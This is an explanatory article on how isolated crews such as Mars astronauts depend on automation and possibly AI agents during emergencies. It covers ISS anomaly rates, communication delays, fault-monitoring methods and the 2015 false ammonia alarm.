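# Reliance on autonomous AI agents for life-critical coordination in isolated habitats

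## Why isolated crews depend on automated systems

An isolated crew is a small group that nobody outside can evacuate, resupply or advise in the time an emergency allows. Astronauts on their way to Mars are the clearest example. Crews at a lunar base, in an Antarctic station in winter, in a submerged submarine or in an undersea habitat fit the definition in some emergencies but not in others. A crew on the Moon, for example, has time to consult Earth about a pump that is slowly wearing out, but not about a hole that will empty the cabin of air in two minutes.

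Isolated crews depend on machinery to supply their air, remove heat, and keep pressure in or water out. Software already runs much of this machinery. Engineers now propose giving AI systems some of the work that distant experts do, such as monitoring data and helping to diagnose faults. Most of the evidence on how far crews could depend on such systems comes from spaceflight, where since the 1960s NASA has recorded faults and who dealt with them.

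### Automation, fault software and AI agents

Automation, broadly, is any machine that does a job without a person at the controls. A thermostat is a simple example, since it only checks whether a reading is above or below a set number. Fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) is conventional software that detects a fault, locates it, and selects and carries out a response that engineers wrote in advance. It cannot compose a new response. The response is often safing, which automatically puts equipment into a safe state before anyone knows what caused the fault.

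An AI agent is software, now usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out a sequence of steps towards a goal by using tools, such as a database search, a message to the crew or a command to a valve. Engineers can list and test every response of a fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) system before launch. They can't do this for an agent because it chooses its steps as it runs, so they have to limit it through the tools and permissions they give it.

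Those permissions depend on what an action does. An information-gathering action gathers evidence without changing the habitat's configuration, such as asking a crew member whether a pipe feels warm or sending a robot to look. An operational action changes the configuration or commits the crew to a response, such as shutting down a cooling loop or ordering everybody into the escape craft. A pre-authorised action is one that people have approved in advance for stated conditions, so the system can run it without asking. All FDIR responses are pre-authorised. It is harder to decide whether any of an agent's operational actions should be. An override is a human command that stops, reverses or replaces what an automated system is doing.

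### What the ground does for the space station

The International Space Station has almost no communication delay, and its crew does little of its own troubleshooting. Vera (2025), in *From Space to Street*, a slide deck from NASA's Ames Research Center, counts about 70 flight controllers over three daily shifts, with a combined 660 or so years of console experience in 22 disciplines. More than 30 engineers in a Mission Evaluation Room support them. *Safe Human Expeditions Beyond Low Earth Orbit (LEO)* (Valinia, Allen et al., 2022) compares this ground team with a notional Mars crew of four, who have about 91 years of relevant work experience between them. The crew's training ranges from plumbing to orbital mechanics, and some of what they learn fades before the flight.

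An anomaly is any system behaviour that people did not expect, whether or not it is dangerous. In *NASA'S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*, Buckland, Parisi and colleagues divide the response to an anomaly into four steps: detecting it, diagnosing it, deciding what to do and doing it. Ground controllers lead every step. They watch the telemetry, the stream of sensor readings from the vehicle, which the crew typically does not see. They diagnose the anomaly by forming a hypothesis and testing it, sometimes by sending commands to the vehicle without the crew's knowledge. When they choose a repair, they know that the next cargo ship can bring a spare part. When the astronauts do the work by hand, someone on the ground follows along and often reads out the steps.

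Monitoring alone is more than a small crew could manage. Valinia and colleagues estimate that it takes about 1,440 expert hours a day, compared with 64 waking hours for four astronauts who did nothing else. Their figure assumes 60 controllers on duty around the clock. If the 70 controllers in Vera's slides are the total across three eight-hour shifts, the estimate falls to about 560 hours a day, still almost nine times what the crew has.

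Written procedures are not enough, because they are, in Vera's phrase, "one failure deep". They cover a single fault, but not a second fault that follows it or a remedy that has an unexpected result. Controllers must then reason about how long they have before harm occurs, what the next worst outcome would be, whether several symptoms have a common cause, and which further signs would confirm their diagnosis.

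In *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*, Parisi, Panontin and colleagues describe how software, ground controllers and astronauts responded to a cooling failure on the International Space Station in December 2013. Fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) software shut down the pump in one of the station's two cooling loops because the fluid had become dangerously cold. The shutdown worked as intended, but it left critical systems at risk of overheating because the other loop could not take the whole load. About 30 alarms sounded. Mission Control told the astronauts to carry on with their normal day. One controller began a time-critical procedure to restart the pump, while others identified which equipment they could switch off and which needed emergency cooling. After half an hour, they saw that the loop was still too cold, although they had commanded its flow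 control valve to bypass the cooling completely. Engineers consulted manufacturing records that exist only on the ground. Four shifts worked around the clock for twelve days, and astronauts finally replaced the pump module on a spacewalk.

The software carried out only one prepared response, at the start, which gave a large team of people time to diagnose the problem.

### How often urgent anomalies happen

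From 2001 to 2019 the station had 67 high-priority anomalies. *Risk trade-space analysis for safe human expeditions to Mars* (Valinia, Folta and colleagues, 2023) counts 33 of these as faults in the vehicle's systems that needed urgent diagnosis, or 1.7 a year. The rate was 3 to 4 a year during the first six years, the "burn-in" phase of a new vehicle. The 11 crewed Apollo missions logged 362 anomalies, of which 35 were significant and urgent, or about 3 per mission. Vera adds the station's Class 2 alarms, which average 29 a year and call for immediate action to avoid injury, death or damage to the station. These alarms can't be counted as faults, because one fault can set off many alarms and some alarms are false, as an ammonia warning on the station in 2015 turned out to be.

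The count also depends on which anomalies are included. Gore, Vera and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Inadequate Human-System Integration Architecture*, find only 18 urgent vehicle faults among the same 67 anomalies, or about one a year. But they also note that the rates of 1.7 and of 3 to 4 exclude spacewalks, and that including them would raise the rates considerably.

If urgent anomalies occur independently at a constant average rate λ, the number in a period t follows a Poisson distribution with mean λt, and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−λt). At 1.7 a year, the expected number during a three-year Mars mission is 1.7 × 3 = 5.1, and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−5.1), or about 99.4%. Other rates and durations give the following results:

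| Rate per year | Mission length | Expected number | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (station average) | 30 days | 0.14 | 13% |
| 1.7 | 400 days | 1.9 | 84% |
| 1.7 | 3 years | 5.1 | 99.4% |
| 1.0 (narrower count) | 3 years | 3.0 | 95% |
| 3.5 (burn-in phase) | 3 years | 10.5 | above 99.9% |

The 400-day row corresponds to a "fast transit" round trip that Valinia and colleagues studied as a way to reduce the crew's exposure to radiation and weightlessness. The shorter trip also reduces the chance of an urgent anomaly, but the probability of facing one would still be more than 80%. Over the full three years, the choice of anomaly rate makes little difference to that probability.

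The rates are less certain than the arithmetic, and there is good reason to doubt that the station's figure would apply to another vehicle. The station is a large structure that regularly receives new parts. A Mars ship might be simpler, which would lower the rate, but it would also be new, and Valinia and colleagues point out that its whole mission would fall within the burn-in phase. Rates can also vary widely between programmes. Apollo's three urgent anomalies in a flight of less than two weeks are equivalent to about 80 or more a year, though the two programmes' criteria may not match exactly. The assumption that faults are independent is also doubtful, because in a common-cause failure a single cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards together, so faults arrive in clusters.

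The record has another limit, which seems to me more serious than the uncertainty in the rate.

The count covers anomalies that the ground helped to resolve. Nobody knows how many of these a crew would have failed to resolve on its own, and Valinia and colleagues describe their curve of unresolved anomalies on a Mars mission as hypothetical.

### When the crew must decide on site

Outside experts can help with a fault only if their reply arrives before the fault causes irreversible harm. Time to effect (T) is the time from the start of the fault to that harm. Round-trip delay (R) is the time a message takes to reach the experts plus the time their reply takes to return, and deliberation (D) is the time they need to think in between. If T is shorter than R + D, a person or system on site has to make the decision.

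During Apollo 13, according to Parisi and colleagues, controllers believed that one of the spacecraft's fuel cells had 18 minutes of power left. In that time, the crew had to start up the lunar module and save the navigation data, and the data transfer alone normally took about 20 minutes. Controllers shortened the procedure as they went and talked the astronauts through it. With the 40-minute round-trip communication delay of a distant Mars mission, the 18 minutes would have passed before any reply arrived.

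The same emergency easily passes the test on the Moon, where NASA expects a round trip of 5 to 14 seconds. But Parisi and colleagues think the rescue might have failed even there, because it required many short questions and confirmations. A fairer test multiplies the round-trip delay, R, by the number of exchanges. Ten exchanges would add at most 2 minutes and 20 seconds of delay on the Moon, compared with 6 hours and 40 minutes if each round trip took 40 minutes.

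The time it takes to bring people together to solve a problem can matter more than the communication delay caused by distance. Gore and colleagues report that when the station has a dangerous anomaly that nobody understands, up to about 40 people respond at once, but the extra group that often joins them, "Team Four", takes 3 to 4 hours to call in. Even with no communication delay, Team Four would be too late for a fault that does its damage within an hour.

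The crew can make decisions on site, but it also needs time to notice the fault and agree on what to do. If T is shorter than that, only a pre-authorised action can happen in time. If the crew has time to think but not to wait for Earth, it has to decide with whatever help the onboard systems can give. An AI agent might be useful in this case. Vera proposes much the same division: onboard systems automate as much as they safely can, the crew acts as sensors and flexible problem solvers, and the ground manages everything that is not urgent.

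The rule is hard to apply because crews seldom know T when a fault begins and must estimate it as part of the diagnosis. A crew that overestimates T will wait for advice that comes too late, while underestimating it may lead the crew to take a drastic and unnecessary step.

Valinia and colleagues worked through a hypothetical repeat of the 2013 cooling failure under Mars conditions, with a communication delay of 20 minutes each way. In their scenario, one astronaut carries out the pump restart, another assists, and the remaining two monitor equipment temperatures. Ground controllers send no commands because their data on the vehicle is 20 minutes old and a command would take another 20 minutes to arrive. If the crew stops at any step to ask the ground a question, the restart halts for at least 40 minutes. Flight controllers whom the team interviewed found the scenario plausible, but it is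 a projection and assumes that the crew succeeds.

### Five settings compared

The settings lack different kinds of help. In the table, the delays for Mars and the Moon come from Parisi and colleagues, the Mars return time from Vera, and the information about the experts aboard the submarine from Valinia and colleagues. Conditions on Earth vary too much by station, vessel and season to be summarized in single figures.

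| Setting | Round-trip delay | Evacuation | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars mission | Up to about 40 minutes | About a year to return, once 3 to 4 weeks out | 4 to 6 |
| Lunar base | 5 to 14 seconds | Days, if a vehicle is ready | Small |
| Antarctic station in winter | Near zero while a satellite link is up | Flights rare, and dependent on weather | Larger than a spacecraft's |
| Submarine | Long silences where the mission requires them | Depends on whether the vessel can surface | 50 to 100 with relevant expertise |
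| Undersea habitat | Near zero over a working link to the surface | Slow, because divers must decompress first | Small |

Submarines cope with limited communication by carrying experts aboard. Parisi and colleagues observe that long expeditions with poor communication tend to have large, experienced crews and plenty of spares, while small crews tend to have either a short mission or a live link to help. A small Mars crew would have neither a short mission nor a live link. Valinia and colleagues found no evidence, inside or outside NASA, on how a small group that depends on its equipment can survive a long expedition without real-time support. Submarines and polar stations can therefore test only parts of the problem.

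NASA formally tracks the risk of crews operating without today's level of ground support. NASA's *Risk of Adverse Mission Outcomes Due to Earth Independent Human-Systems Operations* states that such crews may be unable to respond adequately to unanticipated critical malfunctions or to carry out safety-critical procedures. NASA previously called this the risk of inadequate "human-systems integration architecture". Buckland and colleagues describe it as the risk that the crew cannot keep the vehicle working. NASA's risk board rated it high for Mars missions and for lunar missions of more than 30 days.

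Valinia and colleagues considered four solutions and thought none sufficient alone. Better engineering prevents only foreseen failures. Better radio and laser links carry more data but do not shorten the delay. Selection and training would have to make each astronaut match 8 to 21 people on the ground. The fourth solution was AI, but they did not expect extensions of the methods of the time to anticipate, diagnose and repair unforeseen faults. Gore and colleagues held that machines could support a line of inquiry but not invent one. Those judgements date from 2021 and 2022, before today's AI agents existed, so they are weak evidence about what such agents can do. The staffing shortfall does not depend on the state of AI, and a crew of four would have to rely on machines for most of the monitoring, if nothing else.

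## Communication and coordination when outside help cannot answer in time

A crew can lose outside help in three ways. The experts may be so far away that every message takes minutes to arrive, something may block the radio link for an hour or so, or the link may fail for days or weeks. Onboard software can make better use of the messages that get through and help the crew with work that Earth would otherwise do, such as planning the day, but it cannot shorten the delays or outages.

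### How long the gaps last

McBrayer, Chai and Judd, in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, calculated the delays for four possible missions that leave Earth in 2039. A signal takes 15 to 21 minutes to travel one way while the crew is near Mars. The delay peaks at about 22 minutes between 400 and 500 days into the mission, and the crew then waits at least twice that long for an answer.

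Light takes only about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, but sending the signal through the Deep Space Network, NASA's worldwide set of antennas, takes longer. Parisi and colleagues expect a round trip to take 5 to 14 seconds, but it may take longer. *Communication delay increases procedure time and instructor task load during simulated suturing* (Yeam, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives 3 to 14 seconds for one direction, which would double the longest round-trip delay to 28 seconds.

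The Moon can also block the signal completely. In April 2026 Artemis II carried four astronauts around it, and NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 6* records that the crew lost contact at 6:44 p.m. Eastern time and regained it at about 7:24. Everyone knew the times in advance, so nobody had to wonder whether the silence meant trouble. Four days later the plasma around the capsule cut the link again during re-entry. Eurasia Review's commentary on the mission, *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch*, points out that a capsule falling through the atmosphere can't stop and wait for instructions the way a rover can.

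A Mars crew may also lose contact with some of its own members. One NASA plan has two astronauts land for 30 days while two stay in orbit. McBrayer and colleagues found that, without other satellites to relay the signal, the orbiting ship could contact a northern landing site for just under 8 hours at a time, with gaps of almost 17 hours.

The longest outages come from solar conjunction, when the Sun lies between Earth and Mars, about every 26 months. Charged particles near the Sun distort radio signals passing close to it, so the outage starts before the Sun covers Mars and ends after. Its length depends on the radio frequency. The high-frequency Ka-band stops working when Mars appears within about 1 degree of the Sun, which lasts 2.9 days on average. The lower-frequency X-band becomes unreliable at 2.3 degrees, so it is unreliable for between 11.8 days, the time Mars spends within 2 degrees,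 and 19.6 days, the time it spends within 3.

Assuming that contact is lost when a spacecraft appears within 2 degrees of the Sun as seen from Earth, all four missions that McBrayer and colleagues studied had one outage of about two to three weeks. On the missions with a short stay at Mars, the outage came about two months after departure, when the Sun also blocked satellites at Mars from relaying messages. A relay ahead of or behind Earth on its orbit could send signals around the Sun, but would add about five minutes each way. Controllers put robotic spacecraft into a safe mode until conjunction passes, but a crew has to keep living in the ship.

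An Antarctic winter station has a milder version of this problem. The Earth's curvature hides most communications satellites from the South Pole, and the few that rise above the horizon do so for only part of the day. The U.S. Antarctic Program's *South Pole Satellite FAQs* lists daily windows of about 4, 6 and 3.5 hours for three satellites. According to the program's *South Pole Satellites*, the 6-hour service ended in August 2023. The other two windows add up to at most 7.5 hours of broadband a day, though this total may be out of date because the windows change as the orbits drift.

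For the rest of the day the station uses Iridium, a network of low-orbit satellites, some of which are always in view. The U.S. Antarctic Program's *IMCS Satellite* lists this data link at 38.4 kilobits a second, similar to a dial-up modem. Staff can phone at any hour within station policy, but an email with photographs attached has to wait for the next broadband window. A 10-megabyte ultrasound clip would take about 35 minutes to send, even with no other traffic on the link. Connections elsewhere on the continent are improving, and Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that American airmen in Antarctica now use Starlink satellite internet.

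### What software can do with a message

Suppose a crew member at Mars notices that cooling pump A is running hot and that the pipe beside the idle backup, pump B, feels warm. She records a message describing both problems and asking Earth what to do. An automated intermediary, which is software that handles messages between a crew and outside experts, would transcribe the recording, rank it by urgency, attach habitat data, send it and track the reply. After an outage, it would also compare the habitat's records with Earth's.

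Even transcription can go wrong, because "pump B" and "pump D" sound alike. Ranking messages is harder, and it matters most when the link is slow or has just come back, because messages then have to queue. In Antarctica, the U.S. Antarctic Program's *Information Technology and Communications Services* gives network traffic that supports life and safety priority over personal use. People set that rule in advance, and it sorts traffic by type. A language model could rank individual messages by reading them, but it might put too much weight on alarms. If pump A is hot but still below its alarm limit, the model could place that report behind a batch of science files.

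Ranking by how soon a fault will have an effect would be better, but nobody knows that for an undiagnosed fault. The software could treat every unexplained change as urgent until a person lowers its rank. That is safer, but a crew that reports many small oddities would soon have everything in the queue marked urgent.

Summaries are also risky because they can leave out details needed for a diagnosis. "Pump A overheating, crew requests advice" is accurate, but it omits the warm pipe, which suggests that hot coolant is flowing backwards through the idle pump and returning to pump A. Pump A may not be faulty, but controllers who saw only the summary might tell the crew to take it apart. With text, the software can always send the original as well, since a 150-word message is about 1 kilobyte, which the South Pole's fallback link could carry in about a fifth of a second. The software has to choose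 what to leave out only with video and long sensor records.

The data attached to the message should include the time of each reading, which equipment is running and what the crew has already tried. But software can include only what its sensors measure or what people tell it. If somebody has closed a valve by hand without reporting it, and the valve has no sensor, Earth will receive a precise but outdated description of the habitat.

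Sending messages is the best understood step. *Integrating Human-In-The-Loop AI to Tackle Space Communication Delay Challenges* (Mavrakis, Law and Shum) describes delay-tolerant networking, a method for links that are slow or often interrupted. Each relay stores a message until the next link opens, and the sender can set an expiry time. Eurasia Review warns that an expiry time protects the crew less than it seems to, because an instruction can arrive before it expires and still be wrong for the spacecraft's current state.

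*Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research* (Karasinski, Landon and colleagues, 2025) reviews 20 years of experiments, including one by Tanaka and colleagues in HERA, a sealed NASA habitat where volunteers live through simulated missions. In a routing task, four out of five messages reached their destination when there was no delay, but only one in five did with a delay of 180 seconds. HERA crew members also told interviewers that they ignored messages from mission control that were out of date or unrelated to what they were doing. Ignoring them is usually sensible, but an old message can contain a warning that still applies, and software that automatically hid old messages would hide that warning too.

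When contact returns after an outage, neither side should send new instructions until both agree on what happened. Eurasia Review says they should settle which commands the spacecraft carried out or rejected, which permissions have expired, what configuration is active, and whether old instructions conflict with what the crew has done since. Conventional software can do most of this bookkeeping. A language model might help find conflicts between instructions in ordinary language and log entries, but it could also miss some.

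An AI agent could reasonably send messages without asking, since that changes nothing in the habitat. Holding back a message or carrying out a command from Earth that changes the habitat's configuration is more dangerous. The crew therefore needs to be able to see and reorder the whole queue and open every original message. A command that arrives late should go to a person unless it is pre-authorised for current conditions.

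### Advice that arrives 44 minutes late

The pump example shows how good advice can become harmful by the time it arrives. It assumes a one-way delay of 22 minutes and controllers who answer immediately.

| Minute | In the habitat | On Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The crew reports that pump A is hot and asks for advice | |
| 10 | Pump A stops, and the crew starts pump B | |
| 12 | The crew reports the change | |
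| 22 | | Controllers receive the question and advise closing pump B's valve, to stop the backward flow |
| 34 | | Controllers receive the update and cancel their advice |
| 44 | The advice arrives | |
| 56 | The cancellation arrives | |

The advice to close pump B's valve was correct for conditions at minute 0. When it arrives at minute 44, pump B is the only pump working, and closing its valve would stop the cooling. The cancellation arrives 12 minutes after the advice because the crew sent its update 12 minutes after its question.

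Taking 13 minutes to think would have helped in this case, because the update would have reached the controllers before they replied. But they would still have missed anything that happened in the habitat after minute 13. In general, if the round-trip delay is R minutes and the controllers deliberate for D minutes, their advice arrives at minute R + D but can use only data that left the habitat by minute D. The advice is therefore based on information at least R minutes old, here 44, however long the controllers think.

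Controllers can allow for this by stating their assumptions in the instruction, as in "close pump B's valve only if pump A is still running." Software in the habitat could then check pump A and warn the crew if it has stopped. If the controllers write the condition in a fixed format, the software doesn't need AI to do this. If they write it in ordinary prose, a language model could try to extract the condition, but it might miss an assumption that the controllers thought was too obvious to state.

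### Experiments with delayed communication

Researchers have mostly studied how people cope with communication delays, not how software might handle their messages. Karasinski and colleagues found 15 studies relevant to spaceflight that measured the effects of delay. Eleven looked at the risk and only four at ways to reduce it.

In one of the most realistic studies of communication delay, 3 astronauts on the International Space Station and 18 people on the ground carried out ten tasks, four of them with a 50-second delay each way (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016, *Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station*). The delayed tasks included cleaning, loading a cargo ship and maintaining a spacesuit. According to the NASA review, participants reported significantly lower well-being and poorer communication during the delayed tasks.

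The problem is probably worse than the experiment showed. The station's operations managers had suggested 50 seconds as a delay that would not endanger the station, and the astronauts said afterwards that future studies should include complex and time-critical work. The delay also applied only to voice, text and video. Controllers still received the station's telemetry without the added delay, so they never had to base their advice on old data, as they would on a Mars mission.

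Diamond, Leon and de León (2025), in *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance*, studied mission controllers working with a more Mars-like delay of 20 minutes each way. The study took place during a 21-day analog mission, a simulated mission on Earth in which a crew lives in isolation. The controllers completed every task in real time but left 16.7% incomplete under delay (12.5% of normal tasks and 33.3% of those in which something had gone wrong). They also made errors on six record forms under delay, compared with one in real time. The study was exploratory and covered a single mission, so the exact percentages mean little. But incomplete records are a particular problem for a team that has to work out later what the other side did.

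Delay isn't always harmful. In a laboratory study by Fischer and Mosier, included in the NASA review, teams took longer to repair system failures with a delay, mainly when they communicated by voice. Yet the teams without a delay may have made more incorrect repairs. In field tests simulating Mars exploration, a support team made more frantic decisions with a 5-minute delay than with a 10-minute one, apparently because it still hoped to influence the astronauts in time.

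ESA's *Enabling effective communication for human space exploration beyond Low Earth Orbit* tested Space Braiding, software that organises delayed conversations. Its report similarly suggests that people with a very short delay keep talking as if there were none, so they interrupt each other and their messages cross.

The first delays astronauts will face, at the Moon, will last a few seconds, and Karasinski and colleagues found only two studies of delays that short. *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space* (Upasani, Mosonyi and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to compare six delays from 0 to 12 seconds, with one person acting as the astronaut and another as the flight controller.

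Yeam and colleagues tested one such delay on a medical task. They randomly assigned eight premedical students who had never sutured to two groups of four. A surgeon taught each student over video to place five stitches in a practice pad, with the ordinary lag of 0.4 seconds in one group and a delay of 4 seconds in the other.

The students with the longer delay took 1,471 seconds on average, 86% longer than the 791 seconds the others took. Most of the difference came from the first two stitches, and by the fifth it was no longer statistically significant. The surgeon's workload score rose from 47 to 65 out of 100, and the surgeon's frustration score rose from 44 to 85. The students' workload scores did not differ significantly.

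The paper concludes that suturing small wounds under a delay of this length may be relatively safe, even for people without prior training, but its data don't establish that. Raters who did not know each student's group gave the delayed group an average of 4.6 out of 8 for technique and the other group 6.0. With only four people in each group, a difference of this size was unlikely to reach statistical significance, and it did not (P = 0.13). The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of the delay from about 0.5 points better to 3.2 points worse, and a loss of 3 points would matter to a patient. The workload scores also appear to come from a single surgeon. The evidence that students worked more slowly with the delay is stronger. Slower work may not matter for a small cut, but it would for heavy bleeding.

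Simple rules for writing messages may help crews communicate despite delays. Mosier and Fischer (2023), in *Meeting the Challenge of Transmission Delay*, designed separate protocols for voice and text that help people keep track of which message answers which. They tested the protocols with 24 three-person teams in a laboratory, and also in analog missions. The NASA review reports that crew members trained in the protocols rated communication with mission control about as effective on delayed days as on days without delay. Untrained crews rated it considerably lower. These are the crews' own ratings, and mission control still complained of poor compliance with procedures. Even so, software could apply such rules automatically by numbering each question and attaching the reply to it, which is much simpler than deciding which messages matter.

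### Planning the crew's own day

Crews can also cope with delay by needing fewer messages. Mission control normally plans an astronaut's working day, fitting activities around the people, equipment and time available. If a pump fails on the way to Mars and two astronauts spend the afternoon repairing it, somebody has to reschedule their other tasks. It makes little sense to wait 44 minutes for a new timetable and another 44 for a correction.

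In *Validation of Self-Scheduling Countermeasures in NASA's HERA Campaign 6*, Karasinski, Shelat and Marquez (2025) tested whether software could help crews plan their own schedules. Sixteen crew members on four simulated missions each used a program called Playbook to plan one day for the whole crew, and half of them had scheduling aids. Those with aids finished 20% faster and broke 33% fewer scheduling rules, but neither difference was statistically significant. With eight people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of this size, but chance could also have produced both differences.

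The participants planned a working day, not a response to an emergency. The added time pressure of an emergency might make the aids more valuable, or might leave no time to use them. An aid can also check only the rules it has been given. If no rule covers sleep, it may confirm that two astronauts are free at three o'clock even though one of them has been awake all night.

Crews seem to like planning their own work. Volunteers in a 105-day Mars simulation reported better mood when they had more freedom to do so, but the researchers introduced the communication delay at the same time and could not separate the two effects. Self-scheduling also creates work for mission control, which has to "play 'catch up'" with the crew, according to interviewees in the delay review by Karasinski and colleagues. Until a new schedule arrives, controllers may make plans based on outdated information about what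 an astronaut is doing. The software should therefore include the current schedule in the data it attaches to every urgent message, alongside the state of the pumps.

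## Monitoring the habitat and diagnosing faults

Controllers on Earth do most of the monitoring for faults, such as a hot pump, on the International Space Station. Badger, Higbee and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* that a deep-space ship would have to analyse more of its own data without human help. Its software would have to detect faults and help diagnose their causes, and software that is good at detection may be poor at diagnosis.

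### Four ways to check a reading

In a cabin, for example, a sensor turns the air pressure into an electrical signal. A small computer, here called a data unit, turns the signal into a number and passes it to the central computers. Software can then check the number in several ways.

The simplest monitoring method is a fixed limit, which engineers choose in advance. The software sounds an alarm when a single reading crosses it. According to *Enhancing Future Commercial Space Stations* (Chen, Walker and Williams, 2025), the station keeps its cabin pressure between 96.5 and 102.7 kilopascals. An alarm at the bottom of that range would reveal a large hole quickly, but a leak of 0.45 kilograms of air a day would take about 157 days to lower the pressure from the top of the range to the bottom.

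Engineers therefore also set limits on how fast the pressure falls. On the station, a fall of 0.87 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) a minute or more counts as rapid depressurisation. The smallest leak the station can reliably detect lowers the pressure by 2 mmHg a day. The 0.45-kilogram leak lowers it by only about 0.3 mmHg a day, so this leak could go unnoticed for a long time.

Tighter limits catch smaller faults but cause more false alarms. Waiting for several bad readings in a row can reduce false alarms, and Chen and colleagues report that the station's smoke detection software waits for three. If random noise pushed one reading in 1,000 over the threshold, and the readings were independent, the chance that three given readings in a row would all exceed it would be one in a billion. But dust in a detector would push many readings in a row over the threshold, so the real improvement is smaller.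 Waiting also delays the alarm for a real fire.

FDIR software applies rules to several readings to identify a fault and respond to it. For example, the station's software sounds the emergency alarm for a fast leak only if the pressure is falling quickly and has already dropped by a set amount. It then closes the valves that lead overboard and stops the fans. The software can detect only the faults that engineers wrote rules for, and only where they installed suitable sensors. *Evolution of Hardware and Philosophy of Emergency Response Actions* (Tobias and McMillan, 2023) notes that the station cannot automatically detect most toxic releases, such as a leak of toilet chemicals, so the crew has to raise the alarm by hand. False alarms are also more disruptive with FDIR than with a simple warning light, because the software acts on them.

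A physical model can reveal smaller changes by predicting what each reading should be. The software calculates the expected pressure from known conditions, such as the cabin's temperature and oxygen supply, then subtracts it from the measured pressure to get the residual. If a sealed cabin at 22 °C and 760 mmHg cools by 1 °C, its pressure falls by about 760 ÷ 295 = 2.6 mmHg, since pressure is proportional to absolute temperature. That drop is larger than the one caused in a day by the smallest leak the station can reliably detect. A simple limit can't distinguish this cooling from a leak, but the model accounts for temperature, so the residual stays near zero unless air is escaping.

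Engineers on Earth made a similar comparison when they found a slow ammonia leak that lasted from 2011 to 2017 outside the station. Cowan, Bond and Metcalf (2019), in *The International Space Station (ISS) Port 1 (P1) External Active Thermal Control*, report that the engineers first detected it by tracking the amount of ammonia over time in a cooling loop, which is closed and should not lose any.

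A large residual may mean that the habitat has a fault or that the model is wrong. If an astronaut opens an oxygen valve and nobody enters the change in the software, the pressure will rise above the prediction and cause a false alarm. Somebody has to update the model whenever the crew changes the equipment. Engineers often add a Kalman filter, which combines the prediction with each new reading, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain, so a single noisy reading has little effect. The filter cannot correct for an open valve that the model leaves out.

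Engineers can build anomaly detection without equations by training software on a long record of normal readings. The software then scores new readings by how unusual they are. It might detect that a pump is drawing slightly more current than usual for its speed, even if nobody wrote a rule about that. But the score doesn't identify the cause, and unusual readings are often harmless. If the software checked 5,000 sensors every hour and wrongly flagged one reading in 10,000, the crew would get 12 false alarms a day.

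Software on a new ship would also have little data from normal operation to learn from. If a fault is present during training, the software learns to treat it as normal. If engineers had trained the software on the station's ammonia levels between 2011 and 2017, it might have scored the leak as normal. Vera's slides propose combining rules, physical models and learned methods, but give no error rates for any of them.

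### The ammonia alarm of 14 January 2015

Water collects heat inside the station's modules and passes it through heat exchangers to ammonia outside, which carries it to the radiators. Ammonia does not freeze easily, but even small amounts in the cabin can kill. If a heat exchanger broke, high-pressure ammonia could enter the water loop and then the cabin air.

Each water loop has an accumulator, a small tank whose level shows how much liquid the loop contains. A sudden drop means water is leaking out, while a sudden rise suggests ammonia is getting in. According to Tobias and McMillan, NASA added software in 2012 to detect ammonia leaks and raised the warning to an emergency alarm.

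On 14 January 2015, the accumulator reading in the Node 2 module of the International Space Station (ISS) jumped by 15 percent, to 55 percent full, and the pressure reading in the water loop rose by about 5 kilopascals. *ISS returning to normal following false ammonia leak alert* (Harding, 2015) takes these figures from the notes of the team investigating the anomaly. The software sounded the toxic-atmosphere alarm, stopped the fans and closed the vents between modules, a safing response meant to keep ammonia from spreading. Two seconds after the alarm, three circuit cards in a Node 2 data unit failed their self-tests, and controllers could no longer see the accumulator level.

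Astronaut Samantha Cristoforetti wrote in a logbook published by ESA that she put on an oxygen mask and headed for the Russian segment with three crewmates. That part of the station has no ammonia, and two cosmonauts were already there. The crew checked that nobody was missing and closed the hatch.

A few minutes later, Houston told them it was a false alarm. Controllers had found none of the other signs of a leak, and the data suggested a computer fault. The crew went back to the station, which was unusually quiet because its fans were still off. They were putting away the emergency equipment when Houston ordered them out again. The cabin pressure had risen slightly, as it would if ammonia were entering the air. The station's programme manager said it had looked like "a no-kidding pressure increase", according to CBS News' *Computer glitch briefly triggers fears of ISS ammonia leak* (2015).

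The crew closed the hatch again and found no ammonia in the Russian segment. Controllers shut down the pump in the external cooling loop, bypassed the suspect heat exchanger and released nitrogen to lower the loop's pressure. They did not release the ammonia itself. Cristoforetti wrote that doing so would have crippled the station for a long time. Some equipment would soon overheat without the loop, so control centres in several countries worked out what to switch off.

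The data did not fit a leak. As Harding explains, a fast leak should have quickly filled the accumulator to 100 percent, and a slow one should have raised its level gradually. Instead, the reading jumped partway and then disappeared. Controllers restarted the water loop to get more pressure data, then switched the data unit off and on again. After that, the accumulator reading was normal.

They also found that the response to the alarm had probably caused the rise in cabin pressure, mainly by stopping the ventilation. Switching off equipment may have contributed, as may the crew's masks, which release oxygen into the cabin. The false alarm had therefore produced a sign that seemed to confirm it. A physical model might have predicted the rise, but only if somebody had thought to include the fans and masks.

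An air monitor in the Japanese module could have measured ammonia on the other side of the hatch, but it was unplugged and nobody could reach it. NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015) for that day records that the crew, wearing protective masks, went back in at about 2:06 p.m. Houston time. Two astronauts went ahead to test the air and found no ammonia.

NASA's accounts give the time of the alarm as either 2:49 or 3:58 that morning, and the length of the isolation as roughly 9 to 11 hours. NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015) for 16 January shows that two days after the false alarm, the cooling loop was still out of service and half the electrical loads in three modules were still off.

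### Which steps depended on Earth

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Sound the alarm, stop the fans, close the vents | Onboard software |
| Put on masks, retreat, close the hatch, test the air there | Crew, from memory |
| Look for other signs of a leak | Controllers |
| Call off the first evacuation and order the second | Controllers |
| Shut down the cooling loop and choose which equipment to switch off | Controllers |
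| Restart the water loop and reset the data unit | Controllers, by remote command |
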